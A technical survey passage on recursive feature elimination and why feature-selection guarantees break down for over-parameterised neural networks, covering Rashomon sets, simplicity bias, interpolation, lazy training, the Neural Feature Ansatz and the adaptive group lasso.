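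Recursion still helps find a small set of features that predicts well. Gregorutti and colleagues tested this on satellite images by classifying the land shown by the central pixel of a 3 × 3 block. The 36 features were the brightness of each of the nine pixels in four spectral bands. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had an error of 13% with the five features RFE ranked highest and 48% with the top five from a single ranking. The top ten features in the single ranking included none from one of the spectral bands.

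One of their simulations had 250 features, of which 200 were relevant and belonged to two highly correlated groups. RFE selected fewer than 20 features, while the single ranking selected about 60, and the test errors were similar. RFE's selection suits someone who wants a small predictive set, which *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* describes as RFE's aim, but it leaves out more than 180 relevant features.

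RFE can also fail to keep any good representative of a correlated group. *Using recursive feature elimination in random forest to account for correlated variables* (Darst, Malecki and Engelman, 2018) used genetic data from 680 people, with 356,341 features and a simulated response to a fictitious drug. Five genetic variants affected the response, together with five nearby chemical marks on the DNA. The paper compared the feature rankings from a single random forest and from RFE, which trained 324 forests and removed the lowest-ranked 3% of features in each round.

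| Chromosome of the causal variant | Correlated neighbours | Percentile in one forest | Percentile in RFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 6 | Few | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| 17 | A few, moderately correlated | 96.9 | 44.9 |
| 8 | Many | 85.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | Many | 99.2 | 7.3 |

The causal variants on chromosomes 8 and 10 fell in RFE's ranking, and their close neighbours generally fell too. Keeping the neighbours instead would have been harmless for prediction. Correlation probably spread the importance so thinly that RFE removed whole groups of variants before any member's score could recover. The first round removed more than 10,000 features.

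The signal was also very weak. The first forest explained none of the variation in the response among people left out of its trees. During elimination, the forests explained 19% on average, which is probably an overestimate because RFE had chosen the features using the same people. Darst and colleagues used only one simulated dataset and five causal variants, so their study is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it does.

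Correlated genes can replace one another, so SVM-RFE's unstable gene sets may still predict well. But the instability is a good reason not to read any one set as a list of the genes that matter.

### How much good models can differ

Even when only one minimal set exists, models that predict almost equally well can use different features. Fisher and colleagues measure how much by first defining a single model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

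reliance = (risk after shuffling the feature) / (ordinary risk).

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling the input makes no difference to the model's risk, and 2 means that shuffling doubles it. A *Rashomon set* contains every model in a chosen class whose risk is within ε of a reference model's. It is named after the film in which witnesses describe the same event differently. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in that set.

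For example, let x1 and x2 be standard normal with correlation 0.95, and let the label be x1 plus independent noise of variance 1. The density is positive, and the unique minimal set is x1 alone. The lowest possible risk is 1, and we accept any linear model with risk at most 1.1.

| Model | Risk | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 1.025 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
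| x2 | 1.1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 2x1 − x2 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

The model class reliance for x1 therefore ranges from about 1, for an acceptable model that does not use x1 even though it is the only feature that matters, to about 8, for one that relies on x1 far more than the best model does.

Predictive relevance can show that an individual model depends on a feature. Withholding x1 raises the lowest risk a linear model can achieve by 1 − 0.95², from 1 to about 1.098, so every linear model with a lower risk than that must functionally depend on x1. More generally, a model must depend on a feature if the model's risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by less than the feature's relevance. Using this rule requires knowing how close the model's risk is to the lowest achievable. A model can also depend on a feature with zero relevance, as three of the four models do with x2.

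Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to COMPAS, using records of 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They considered kernel models that predict the COMPAS score and set ε to 10% of a cross-validated loss. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, taken together, ranged from 1.77 to 3.61, so every good model in the class relied on them. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. To draw conclusions about COMPAS itself, they had to assume that the class contains a good model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

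They also retrained the model without race and sex, which lowered the loss on held-out defendants by 6%. A retraining test like RFE's would therefore have discarded both features. Yet the range allows for equally acceptable models in which shuffling race and sex would raise the loss by up to 56%.

These ranges are hard to compute for deep networks because the method requires finding the models with the highest and lowest reliance in the whole class. In 2019, Fisher and colleagues described this as an open problem for neural networks. The results can also depend on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures computed over Rashomon sets are unstable.

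### Which features trained networks use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They found that such models can behave very differently in deployment, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. Held-out accuracy does not show which of these models training produced, just as it could not distinguish the models that used different copies of a feature.

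Even when many good models exist, training may favor some of them over others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues trained networks on problems where several patterns each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity. Each image in one dataset joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and either half was enough to determine the label.

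They then shuffled one pattern at a time across the test examples. When they shuffled the simplest pattern, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance. When they shuffled all the others, it stayed at 1.00. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied entirely on the simplest pattern, a tendency called *simplicity bias*.

Neither half of these joined images has any predictive relevance by the withholding test, because the other half is sufficient, but networks reliably learn to use the digit. RFE with shuffling scores could correctly identify the digit as the half the original network relies on, since the photograph would score zero and RFE would remove it first. A score based on retraining without each half could not distinguish them, provided that the network retrained without the digit learned to use the photograph.

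Shah and colleagues built their datasets so that the patterns were easy to separate. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such work relies on partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature in this sense. They define simplicity bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. A simple pattern may involve many inputs, as a digit covers many pixels, so simplicity bias does not imply that a network uses only a few inputs. Two neighbouring pixels are equally simple, so simplicity bias also gives little reason to expect a network to rely on one more than the other, and randomness in training may determine which it uses.

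Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested how much these random parts matter. They trained 100 networks per setting and varied the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They held the other sources of randomness fixed. For pairs of networks with similar accuracy that assigned the same class to the same input, they compared the features that four attribution methods ranked highest. (An attribution method gives each input feature a score for its part in one prediction.)

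Networks with similar accuracy could rank different features highest. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally led to the least agreement, while on two image datasets the source of randomness mattered less. Changing the initial weights also often produced fewer near-optimal networks than other sources of randomness did, but the predictions of those networks disagreed more, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they differ.

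Two networks may both depend on every input but weight the inputs differently, so different top-ranked features do not prove that the networks depend on different inputs. Apicella and colleagues are careful to present their results as evidence about attribution scores rather than about the networks' internal mechanisms.

Larger differences appear between types of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared Shapley values for pairs of models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between feature scores was below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed much more closely than models of different types, such as tree-based and linear ones. In one illustration, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions contribute most in one and age in the other.

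The 35.4% may overstate how often the disagreement matters, because a rank correlation also counts changes in the order of features that barely affect the prediction. "The same predictions" means only that the models' yes-or-no classifications match. The models can still compute different probabilities, and they can differ even more on inputs outside the dataset. If they computed the same function on every input, their Shapley values would be identical when calculated against the same background data, so the disagreement reflects real differences between the models that don't show up in their classifications.

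## Which conditions fail for over-parameterised networks?

Networks that predict equally well can use different features, so the result of retraining a network without a feature depends partly on which solution training reaches. The risk-RFE theorem rules this out with conditions on the loss, the function class, the training and the features. A network is over-parameterised if it has enough adjustable weights to fit the training data exactly in many ways. The condition on the loss holds for such networks because squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) are convex in the network's output.

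### The function class

A fully connected network satisfies the theorem's nestedness condition. Risk-RFE removes feature j by setting it to zero, and setting column j of the first-layer weights to zero has the same effect on the output, so every function available after a removal was already available before it. Wide networks are also dense, because one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. If there is a single correct set of features and a positive risk gap, Risk-RFE can then remove the irrelevant features in any order.

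A convolutional network passes the same small filter over the whole image, so it has no separate column of weights for each pixel. With a pixel blanked, the network may therefore compute a function that no setting of its weights would produce on the full image. For these networks, the argument has to rest on denseness alone.

Both properties concern the functions that a network can compute. The trouble starts with the function that training finds.

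### Training does not find an exact minimum

The theorem applies to the exact minimum of a convex objective. A network's objective is not convex in its weights, even when the loss is convex in the output. For example, if the label is |x|, the network f(x) = max(w₁x, 0) + max(w₂x, 0) fits it perfectly with weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Their midpoint, (0, 0), gives f(x) = 0 for every x, so the loss is higher there than at either solution.

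The proof still works if training always ends within a small error η of the lowest objective. A safe removal then raises the recorded objective by at most εₙ + η, where εₙ is the statistical error from the earlier proof, and a harmful removal raises it by at least ε₀ − εₙ − η. The two can be told apart if εₙ + η is less than half the risk gap ε₀. For a deep network, however, usually nobody can certify a value of η for the penalised objective.

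In practice, the result also depends on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so two networks trained on the same features with different seeds will have somewhat different risks. If this difference is larger than the risk gap, retraining once per feature is not enough to tell which feature matters.

Anyone running RFE on a network can measure this directly:

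1. Train K networks with the feature and K without it, using the same K seeds for both groups.
2. Calculate each network's average loss on the same held-out examples.
3. Subtract the losses in pairs, seed by seed, and find the mean and standard deviation of the K differences.
4. Divide the standard deviation by √K to get the standard error of the mean.

Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and removing a feature lowers mean accuracy by 0.1 points. Detecting that drop four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 140 networks per group if the paired results are uncorrelated, and half as many if their correlation is 0.5. The standard error across seeds omits the uncertainty from the finite held-out set, which more seeds do not reduce.

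RFE then makes the problem worse by removing the input with the smallest of many noisy scores. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. If all of them were equally important, the lowest estimated score would fall about 3.2 standard errors below the true value, and RFE would remove that pixel. Retraining without each remaining pixel in every round would take about 308,000 training runs per seed.

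Sometimes the random seed determines whether a network learns the problem. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compared several training methods from ten random initialisations each, on problems where networks can fit the training data long before they generalise. On an XOR problem, where the label depends on whether two inputs agree, only 20% of the runs with one method generalised, while every run with three other methods did. If a network performs at chance with all its features, it will still perform at chance when a relevant one is removed, so a single unlucky seed could make an essential feature look useless.

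### Interpolation hides the effect of a removal

Over-parameterised networks often do reach the lowest possible training error, zero, by fitting every training example exactly. This is called interpolation, and it causes a different problem for RFE that occurs even in linear regression.

For example, a training set might have three examples with six independent, normally distributed features. The label equals x1, and the other five features are irrelevant. Least squares has six weights and only three equations to satisfy, so it fits all three labels exactly. It still fits them exactly when five, four or three features remain, whichever they are.

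The first three removals therefore don't increase the training error. All the scores are tied at zero, so RFE has to break the ties at random. Three of the six features survive, so x1 is lost with probability 1/2. If x1 survives, RFE removes the other two features and correctly ends with x1 alone. If x1 is lost, any further removal raises the error, so RFE stops with three irrelevant features that still allow a perfect fit to the training data.

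If d features outnumber n examples, a given relevant feature survives the removals that leave training error unchanged with probability n/d. For a dataset the size of the colon study, with 2,000 genes and 62 samples, that probability is 3.1%. Dasgupta and colleagues limit risk-RFE for unpenalised linear regression to problems with no more features than examples, because identifiability fails otherwise.

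A wide network can do worse than least squares. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, constructed a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n examples with d features. One such network is

f(x) = Σ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0),

where a combines the features into a single number and each of the n hidden units switches on at its own threshold bⱼ. Sort the examples by a·x and put one threshold just below each. Each successive unit can then correct the next example without disturbing the earlier ones. This works even if a picks out a single feature, provided that its values on the n examples all differ. In the example with six features, a network trained to zero error could lose any five of them at no cost, so x1 would survive with probability only 1/6. Gradient descent may fail to find such a jagged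 function, but then the training error rises because optimisation is hard, which is no evidence of relevance either.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can fit random labels. When they randomised the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance. Networks also fitted the training set when the researchers replaced the images with random noise. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, Inception fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. Because a network can reach zero training error on pure noise, zero training error after features are removed does not show that the remaining features are sufficient.

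The same experiments undermine the theorem's complexity condition, because a network from a class that fits random labels can have zero training error while its risk is as bad as guessing.

A large function class is not enough to make the consistency guarantee fail. The Gaussian kernel's function space is infinite-dimensional and, like an over-parameterised network, can fit any labels on distinct inputs. The theorem still covers it because the penalty shrinks slowly enough to limit how complicated the chosen function can be. Over-parameterised networks usually train with a much weaker penalty or none.

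### Three repairs

One repair is to score each removal by held-out risk. Another is to go back to the norm criterion of the original RFE, since the size of the weights can differ even when the training error does not. Both can be worked out for the example with six features if training picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero. These are averages over random training sets:

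| Features available | Training error | Squared norm of the weights | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without one irrelevant feature | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Without x1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Both repairs distinguish x1 from the irrelevant features on average, although a single set of three examples may give a different order.

When the labels contain noise, held-out risk is a poor guide to when to stop removing features. With noise of variance 0.1, the average risk is 0.75 with all six features and 0.80 after one harmless removal. Removing x1 instead would have raised it to 4.4, so the order of removal is still right, but a rule that stops at the first rise would keep all six features. With four features left, the average risk is infinite because some sets of three examples produce enormous weights. The risk rises even though the removed features carried no information, because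 the model has fewer ways to spread out the noise it fits. Held-out risk measures how well the trained model does, and an interpolating model's risk can be far above the lowest achievable risk.

The norm criterion can rank features well even when the model predicts badly. With 2,000 independent features and 62 examples, the exact fit with the smallest norm gives x1 a weight of about 0.03 instead of 1. Its risk is 0.97, hardly better than always predicting 0. But the irrelevant features typically have weights of about 0.004, so x1 still ranks first.

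This relies on independent features and a linear model. With a Gaussian kernel, the norm criterion almost always failed in the hardest of Dasgupta and colleagues' simulations. In a network, it is also unclear which norm to use, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, if a hidden unit outputs max(a·x, 0), multiplying its first-layer weights a by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the network's output unchanged.

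The remaining fix is to add an explicit penalty, as the theorem requires. This breaks the ties, but if the penalty is very weak, the regularised risk of an interpolating linear model is roughly λ times its squared norm, so ranking features by this risk gives the same order as the norm criterion. The two rankings can differ only if the penalty is strong enough to prevent interpolation.

Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, is often too weak to stop a network from fitting random labels. Zhang and colleagues found that Inception and fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly with weight decay, although AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, Inception fitted about 90% of the random labels with its regularisers on. With the true CIFAR-10 labels, data augmentation and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so it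 generalised fairly well without either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes this as a puzzle, because the class of functions is not simple and yet the learning algorithm generalises. Part of the explanation must be which of the many exact fits training selects, and that choice also affects which inputs the network uses.

### Lazy training

In some networks, training hardly moves the weights. *Lazy training* is the name that Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave to this behaviour. Near the initial weights w₀, the output is approximately

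f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. This is linear in w. If training ends before w has moved far enough to spoil the approximation, the network behaves like a kernel machine with the fixed kernel k(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x)·∇f(w₀, x′).

Whether this happens depends on the model's scale. If we multiply a network's output by a large number α, its weights only have to move about 1/α as far to fit the same labels, so the derivatives barely change. Large initial weights can have the same effect, and so can large width under some common scalings.

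Lazy training would resolve much of the difficulty with optimisation by making the problem convex. Chizat and colleagues prove that an over-parameterised lazy network converges to the global minimum under certain conditions. Risk-RFE's guarantee could then apply, given a suitable penalty and a kernel that meets the theorem's conditions.

A lazy network does not learn which inputs matter. In a very wide, fully connected network with independent normal initial weights of equal variance, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so it treats every coordinate alike, whatever the labels are. Irrelevant features continue to affect the output, and only elimination can remove them.

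Networks that perform well do not seem to train in the lazy regime. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues compared wide versions of two standard networks with linearised versions of the same networks.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

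The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much lazy training reduces accuracy, because the linearised networks did not fit even their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which makes gradient descent very slow in some directions. They cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, still well below the standard networks. They conclude that networks whose units move during training can select features in high dimensions, though theory did not yet explain how.

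### How initialisation produces sparsity

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out this selection exactly for a *diagonal network*,

f(x) = Σ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²)xᵢ,

where every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α. The output is linear in x, with weight βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² on feature i. The network can therefore compute exactly the same functions as linear regression, but gradient descent chooses differently among the exact fits. As α grows, the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. As α shrinks to zero, it approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to be sparse, like a Lasso solution.

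The sparsity arises because each uᵢ grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to how well its feature matches the current errors. Suppose u₁ and u₂ both start at 0.001, and the first feature matches the errors twice as well as the second. While the errors stay roughly constant, both grow exponentially. When u₁ reaches 1, u₂ is only about 0.03, so the squares that determine the features' weights are 1 and 0.001. If both had started at 100, they would have needed to change very little, and the second feature's weight would have changed by about half as much as the first's.

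This greatly affects how much data the network needs. With d independent normal features, of which r are relevant, both solutions reach zero training error, but the sparse one generalises well with on the order of r log d examples, while the one with the smallest sum of squared weights needs on the order of d.

The sparse limit can be hard to reach. With two layers, α may have to be exponentially small, and training then starts close to a point where the gradient vanishes. Deeper diagonal networks need a much less extreme α. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments on ordinary nonlinear networks, standard initialisation was on the border between the two regimes. Networks with 5,000 hidden units all reached 100% training accuracy on MNIST, but their test error was about 1.4% with small or standard initial weights and about 2.4% with weights at least 50 times the standard size.

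The scale of the initial weights can change which features a trained network uses, but the conditions on nestedness and denseness do not include it because it is not part of the function class. A preference for sparse solutions also has the Lasso's weakness with correlated features.

### Do first-layer weights concentrate on useful inputs?

For deep nonlinear networks there is no comparable formula, but there is a widely tested conjecture. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, compared a network's first-layer weights W with its average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

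AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xₖ)∇f(xₖ)ᵀ,

where ∇ is now the derivative with respect to the input. The j-th diagonal entry is the average squared derivative of the output with respect to feature j. The j-th diagonal entry of WᵀW is the squared length of that feature's column of weights, a natural counterpart of the squared weight in the original RFE. The conjecture, known as the Neural Feature Ansatz, is that after training WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP or to some power of it. If so, long columns belong to the inputs that affect the output most.

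On four classification tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between the two matrices was at least 0.97. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained two networks to detect glasses, one with its first layer frozen. Both fitted the training data equally well, but only the fully trained network had weights that concentrated on the pixels around the eyes, and its test error was much lower.

These weights can reveal that a network depends on unexpected inputs. A network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy had its largest first-layer weights on the eyes. Its accuracy fell by 3.66 points when Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave every test face the same person's lips, and by 27.22 points when they gave every face the same eyes. This is good evidence that the trained network relied more on the eyes than on the lips, though a network retrained without the eyes might have learned to use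 the lips.

The inputs that a network uses can also change after it has fitted the training data. In an experiment on classifying images of aeroplanes and trucks, each image had a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network reached nearly 100% training accuracy when its test accuracy was roughly 80%. As training continued, its first-layer weights shifted to the star, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. A feature's importance score would therefore have depended on when training stopped, even though training accuracy barely changed.

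Later work has proved the ansatz in some cases and refuted it in others. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that in a linear network with L layers, WᵀW equals the AGOP to the power 1/L if adjacent layers start out balanced. With weight decay, the relation holds in the limit even if the layers start out unbalanced. The paper also gives a nonlinear counterexample, max(x1, 0) + max(x2, 0), for which the relation fails at every power. This mismatch would not affect a ranking of the inputs, because x1 and x2 have equal weight in both matrices.

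*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious counterexample for feature selection. The label is 0.02·x1x2 + x3x4, and almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, small changes to x1 or x2 affect the output slightly, while changing x3 or x4 alone has no effect because the other is zero. The AGOP therefore concentrates on x1 and x2. But the network must also fit the rare inputs where x3x4 is large, and weight decay makes it do so with large weights on x3 and x4. In a trained network, the cosine similarity between the AGOP and WᵀW was below 0.068, where 1 would mean they were proportional. RFE would remove x3 or x4 first if it used average derivatives, and x1 or x2 first if it used the column lengths of W, even though the network's output depends on all four.

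Boix-Adsera and colleagues also derived a relation that must hold whenever training with weight decay λ has reached a point where the gradient is zero. For the first layer, it implies that

squared length of column j = −(1/(nλ)) Σ xₖⱼ · ∂Lₖ/∂xₖⱼ,

where Lₖ is the loss on example k. Weight decay constantly shrinks the column, and it keeps a positive length only if the loss pulls the other way. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant feature will usually match some of the errors by chance, so its column need not shrink to zero.

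*Recursive feature machines* turn the ansatz into an algorithm. They fit a kernel machine, calculate its AGOP, use it to rescale the inputs, and repeat. Unlike recursive feature elimination, they reweight inputs rather than remove them. Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested two versions on problems with 50 inputs, where the label was the sign of the product of two, three or four of them. Both versions concentrated on the right inputs, using 500 examples for products of two inputs, 5,000 for three and 50,000 for four. Across 120 tabular datasets, the gain from reweighting was small, with the original version averaging 85.10% accuracy, compared with 83.71% for a kernel machine without reweighting.

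Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, connected linear recursive feature machines to classical sparse recovery algorithms and showed that they outperformed deep linear networks on sparse regression. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) then analysed each update in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the data are unlimited, the first update finds exactly the directions that matter, and later updates only change their weights. With n examples, the error is of order √(d/n) and does not accumulate over the iterations, even though each one reuses the same data.

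This result is encouraging for recursive methods, but it does not cover the setting where RFE has trouble. An error of √(d/n) is small only when examples greatly outnumber features. The algorithm also finds directions, which may not correspond to individual inputs. For example, the average brightness of an image is a single direction that depends on every pixel. And because the update adds a small constant to every direction, the weight of an irrelevant direction never reaches zero.

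### Pixels and token positions

Feature learning can help find a sparse set of inputs only if the problem has one. Suppose an image has 1,000 locations, all grey except for one, chosen at random, which contains a small black or white mark. The mark's colour determines whether the label is 1 or −1.

Withholding one location hides the mark in one image out of 1,000. The best prediction for that image is 0, so the squared-error risk rises from 0 to 0.001. Every location is relevant, so the correct set contains all 1,000, but each has a risk gap of only 0.001. With the threshold of n^(−1/3) from the earlier examples, the proof for risk-RFE would need about eight billion training examples. Keeping the best 100 locations would leave a risk of 0.9, even though a single location determines the label in any particular image.

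Real objects cover many neighbouring pixels, so withholding one pixel usually increases the risk even less. Which pixels are relevant also depends on where the object is in the image. A single pixel can therefore have a negligible risk gap even when a network solves the problem almost perfectly.

The same difficulty arises with text when the features are positions in a sequence. If each word is one token, "not" is the fourth token in "The film was not good" and the sixth in "I thought the film was not good". It reverses the meaning of both sentences, but neither position has the same role in every text. Removing the fourth position from every text would delete a negation from some and an unimportant word from others.

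Radhakrishnan and colleagues did find a small set of useful pixels in their photographs of faces. They kept the 2% of pixel values with the largest first-layer weights and retrained the network on those alone, and accuracy consistently improved. The set could be small because the eyes and mouth are in about the same place in every photograph. The star in the corner of the aeroplane and truck images was also in a fixed position.

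Dasgupta and colleagues discuss applying risk-RFE to images, where the features are the amounts of each colour in the picture, and to proteins, where they are counts of short subsequences anywhere in the chain. Each of these features means the same thing in every example, so it can be relevant or irrelevant to the problem as a whole, as the theorem's single correct set of features requires.

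## Can feature selection with deep networks be given a guarantee?

When each input means the same thing in every example, as in a table of measurements, there can be a correct set of features for a network to find. Since 2020, researchers have proved that several procedures find this set as the amount of data grows. Most of these theorems are about the network that exactly minimises a penalised objective, but gradient descent may return a different one. How useful a theorem is in practice depends on how much of its argument still holds for the network that gradient descent returns.

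### Many weights, one function

A network's weights are not identifiable, because many settings compute the same function and no amount of data can distinguish them. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output of such a network unchanged. So does flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With 20 hidden units, swaps and sign flips alone give 20! × 2²⁰, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴, settings for one function.

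When a network has more hidden units than it needs, infinitely many weight settings compute the same function. Suppose the true function is tanh(x1) and the network has two hidden units. The setting tanh(x1) + 0 × tanh(5x2) computes this function, and still does if 5 is replaced by 500. The unit that receives x2 has an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights can take any value. The first-layer column for x2 can therefore be far from zero even though the output does not depend on x2.

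All of these settings depend on x1 and none depends on x2. Weights that compute the same function depend on the same inputs, so the set of inputs can be identifiable even though the weights are not, provided that the data determine the function. If x2 were an exact copy of x1, the data would not determine the function, because tanh(x1) and tanh(x2) would fit equally well.

### The adaptive group lasso

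An ordinary Lasso on the first-layer weights is a clumsy way to remove inputs. A feature drops out only when every weight in its column reaches zero, and the Lasso penalises those weights separately. The *group lasso* instead penalises the length of the whole column, minimising

(1/n) Σ (yₖ − f(xₖ))² + λ Σ ‖column j‖.

Because the length is not squared, the penalty shrinks a short column just as strongly as a long one and can reduce it to exactly zero, whereas weight decay has less effect as a column gets shorter.

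The group lasso charges every feature the same price, which is also what causes trouble for the Lasso in linear models. In a second paper, on deep networks, Dinh and Ho used the remedy that Zou had proposed for linear regression. They train once with the group lasso, then train again with the penalty

ζ Σ ‖column j‖ / ‖column j after the first run‖^γ.

With γ = 2, the penalty per unit of length is ζ for a feature whose column had length 1 after the first run, and 10,000ζ for one whose column had length 0.01.

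If the network has spare units, the first run needs a penalty too. Without one, a dead unit could leave an irrelevant feature with large weights, and the second run would treat that feature as important. In their earlier paper, Dinh and Ho could start from an unpenalised fit because they assumed that the network had exactly as many units as the true function needs.

### How the proof works

Dinh and Ho assume that the label is f\*(x) plus noise, where f\* is a function the network can compute. They also assume that the inputs have a positive density and that the activation functions are analytic, meaning a power series describes them around every point. Tanh is analytic, but the ReLU, max(z, 0), is not, because of its kink at zero. Under these assumptions, a network reaches the lowest possible squared-error risk only if it computes f\* exactly.

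In every such optimal network, the column of each relevant feature has length at least some c₀ > 0. If optimal networks could have arbitrarily short columns for a relevant feature, then some optimal network would have a column of length zero for it, because the theorem confines all weights to a bounded range. That network would ignore the feature, which is impossible because f\* depends on it.

Setting the weight columns of irrelevant features to zero in an optimal network gives another optimal network with a smaller penalty, so the group lasso favours optimal networks with no weight on those features.

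The next step is to show that the trained weights are close to optimal ones. With enough data, the trained network's risk is close to the lowest possible, but this does not by itself mean that the weights are near an optimum. The usual argument assumes that the risk curves upward in every direction around a single best point, so a small excess risk implies a small distance from that point. This argument fails because dead units create directions in which the risk does not rise.

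Dinh and Ho illustrate the problem with the function (a − b)², which is zero along the whole line a = b. A point with a tiny value may be far from any particular minimum, but it must be close to the line. In fact, the function equals twice the squared distance to the line. The *Łojasiewicz inequality* extends this idea to every analytic function on a bounded region:

risk − lowest risk ≥ c · (distance to the nearest optimal weights)^ν,

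for some positive numbers c and ν. It replaces the assumption about curvature and allows the set of optimal weights to have any shape. It follows that after the first run, irrelevant columns shrink towards zero as the data grow, while relevant ones keep a positive length.

Suppose the second run leaves an irrelevant feature with a column of nonzero length ℓ. With high probability, deleting the column raises the empirical risk by at most Mℓ, where M is a constant. Deleting it also removes a penalty of ζℓ divided by a power of the column's length after the first run, which is close to zero. If ζ shrinks slowly enough, this penalty eventually exceeds Mℓ, so deletion would lower the objective. That is impossible if training has found the minimum. The probability of selecting exactly the correct set therefore tends to one.

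The Łojasiewicz inequality guarantees that ν exists but does not give its value, and the speed of convergence depends on it. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on the irrelevant columns after the first run shrinks like n^(−1/(4(ν−1))). A thousandfold increase in data reduces this bound by a factor of about 5.6 if ν = 2, but only 1.2 if ν = 10. The allowed range for ζ also depends on ν, so a user cannot work out from the theorem how to set the penalty for a particular dataset.

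### What the theorem leaves out

Like the adaptive Lasso, the method does not need an irrepresentable condition. Its assumptions about the network are harder to meet than those about the inputs:

- The true function belongs to the class of functions that the network can compute.
- The activation functions are analytic, which excludes ReLU networks.
- The size of the network stays fixed as the number of examples grows.
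- Both training runs find the exact minimum.

A network of fixed size can have many spare units, so the theorem covers networks with far more weights than necessary. However, the examples eventually outnumber the weights, and the network can then no longer fit all the noise. The theorem therefore does not show what happens to a network that interpolates. Dinh and Ho leave the case where features outnumber examples to future work.

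The requirement of an exact minimum matters more in the first run than in the second. In the second run, shortening a heavily penalized column even slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the risk, so any local minimum must drop that feature, whether or not the minimum is global. But if the first run ends at a bad solution, a relevant feature may have a very short column, and the second run will then remove it.

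Dinh and Ho tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 examples and 50 inputs, of which 10 were relevant. The networks had three hidden layers of 20 units. The adaptive method selected exactly the correct set in 63 of the 100 runs, while the plain group lasso never did. Apart from one run in which both methods chose a constant function, the group lasso always kept every relevant input and some irrelevant ones. The adaptive method erred mostly by removing relevant inputs, as expected when the first run leaves some relevant columns too short.

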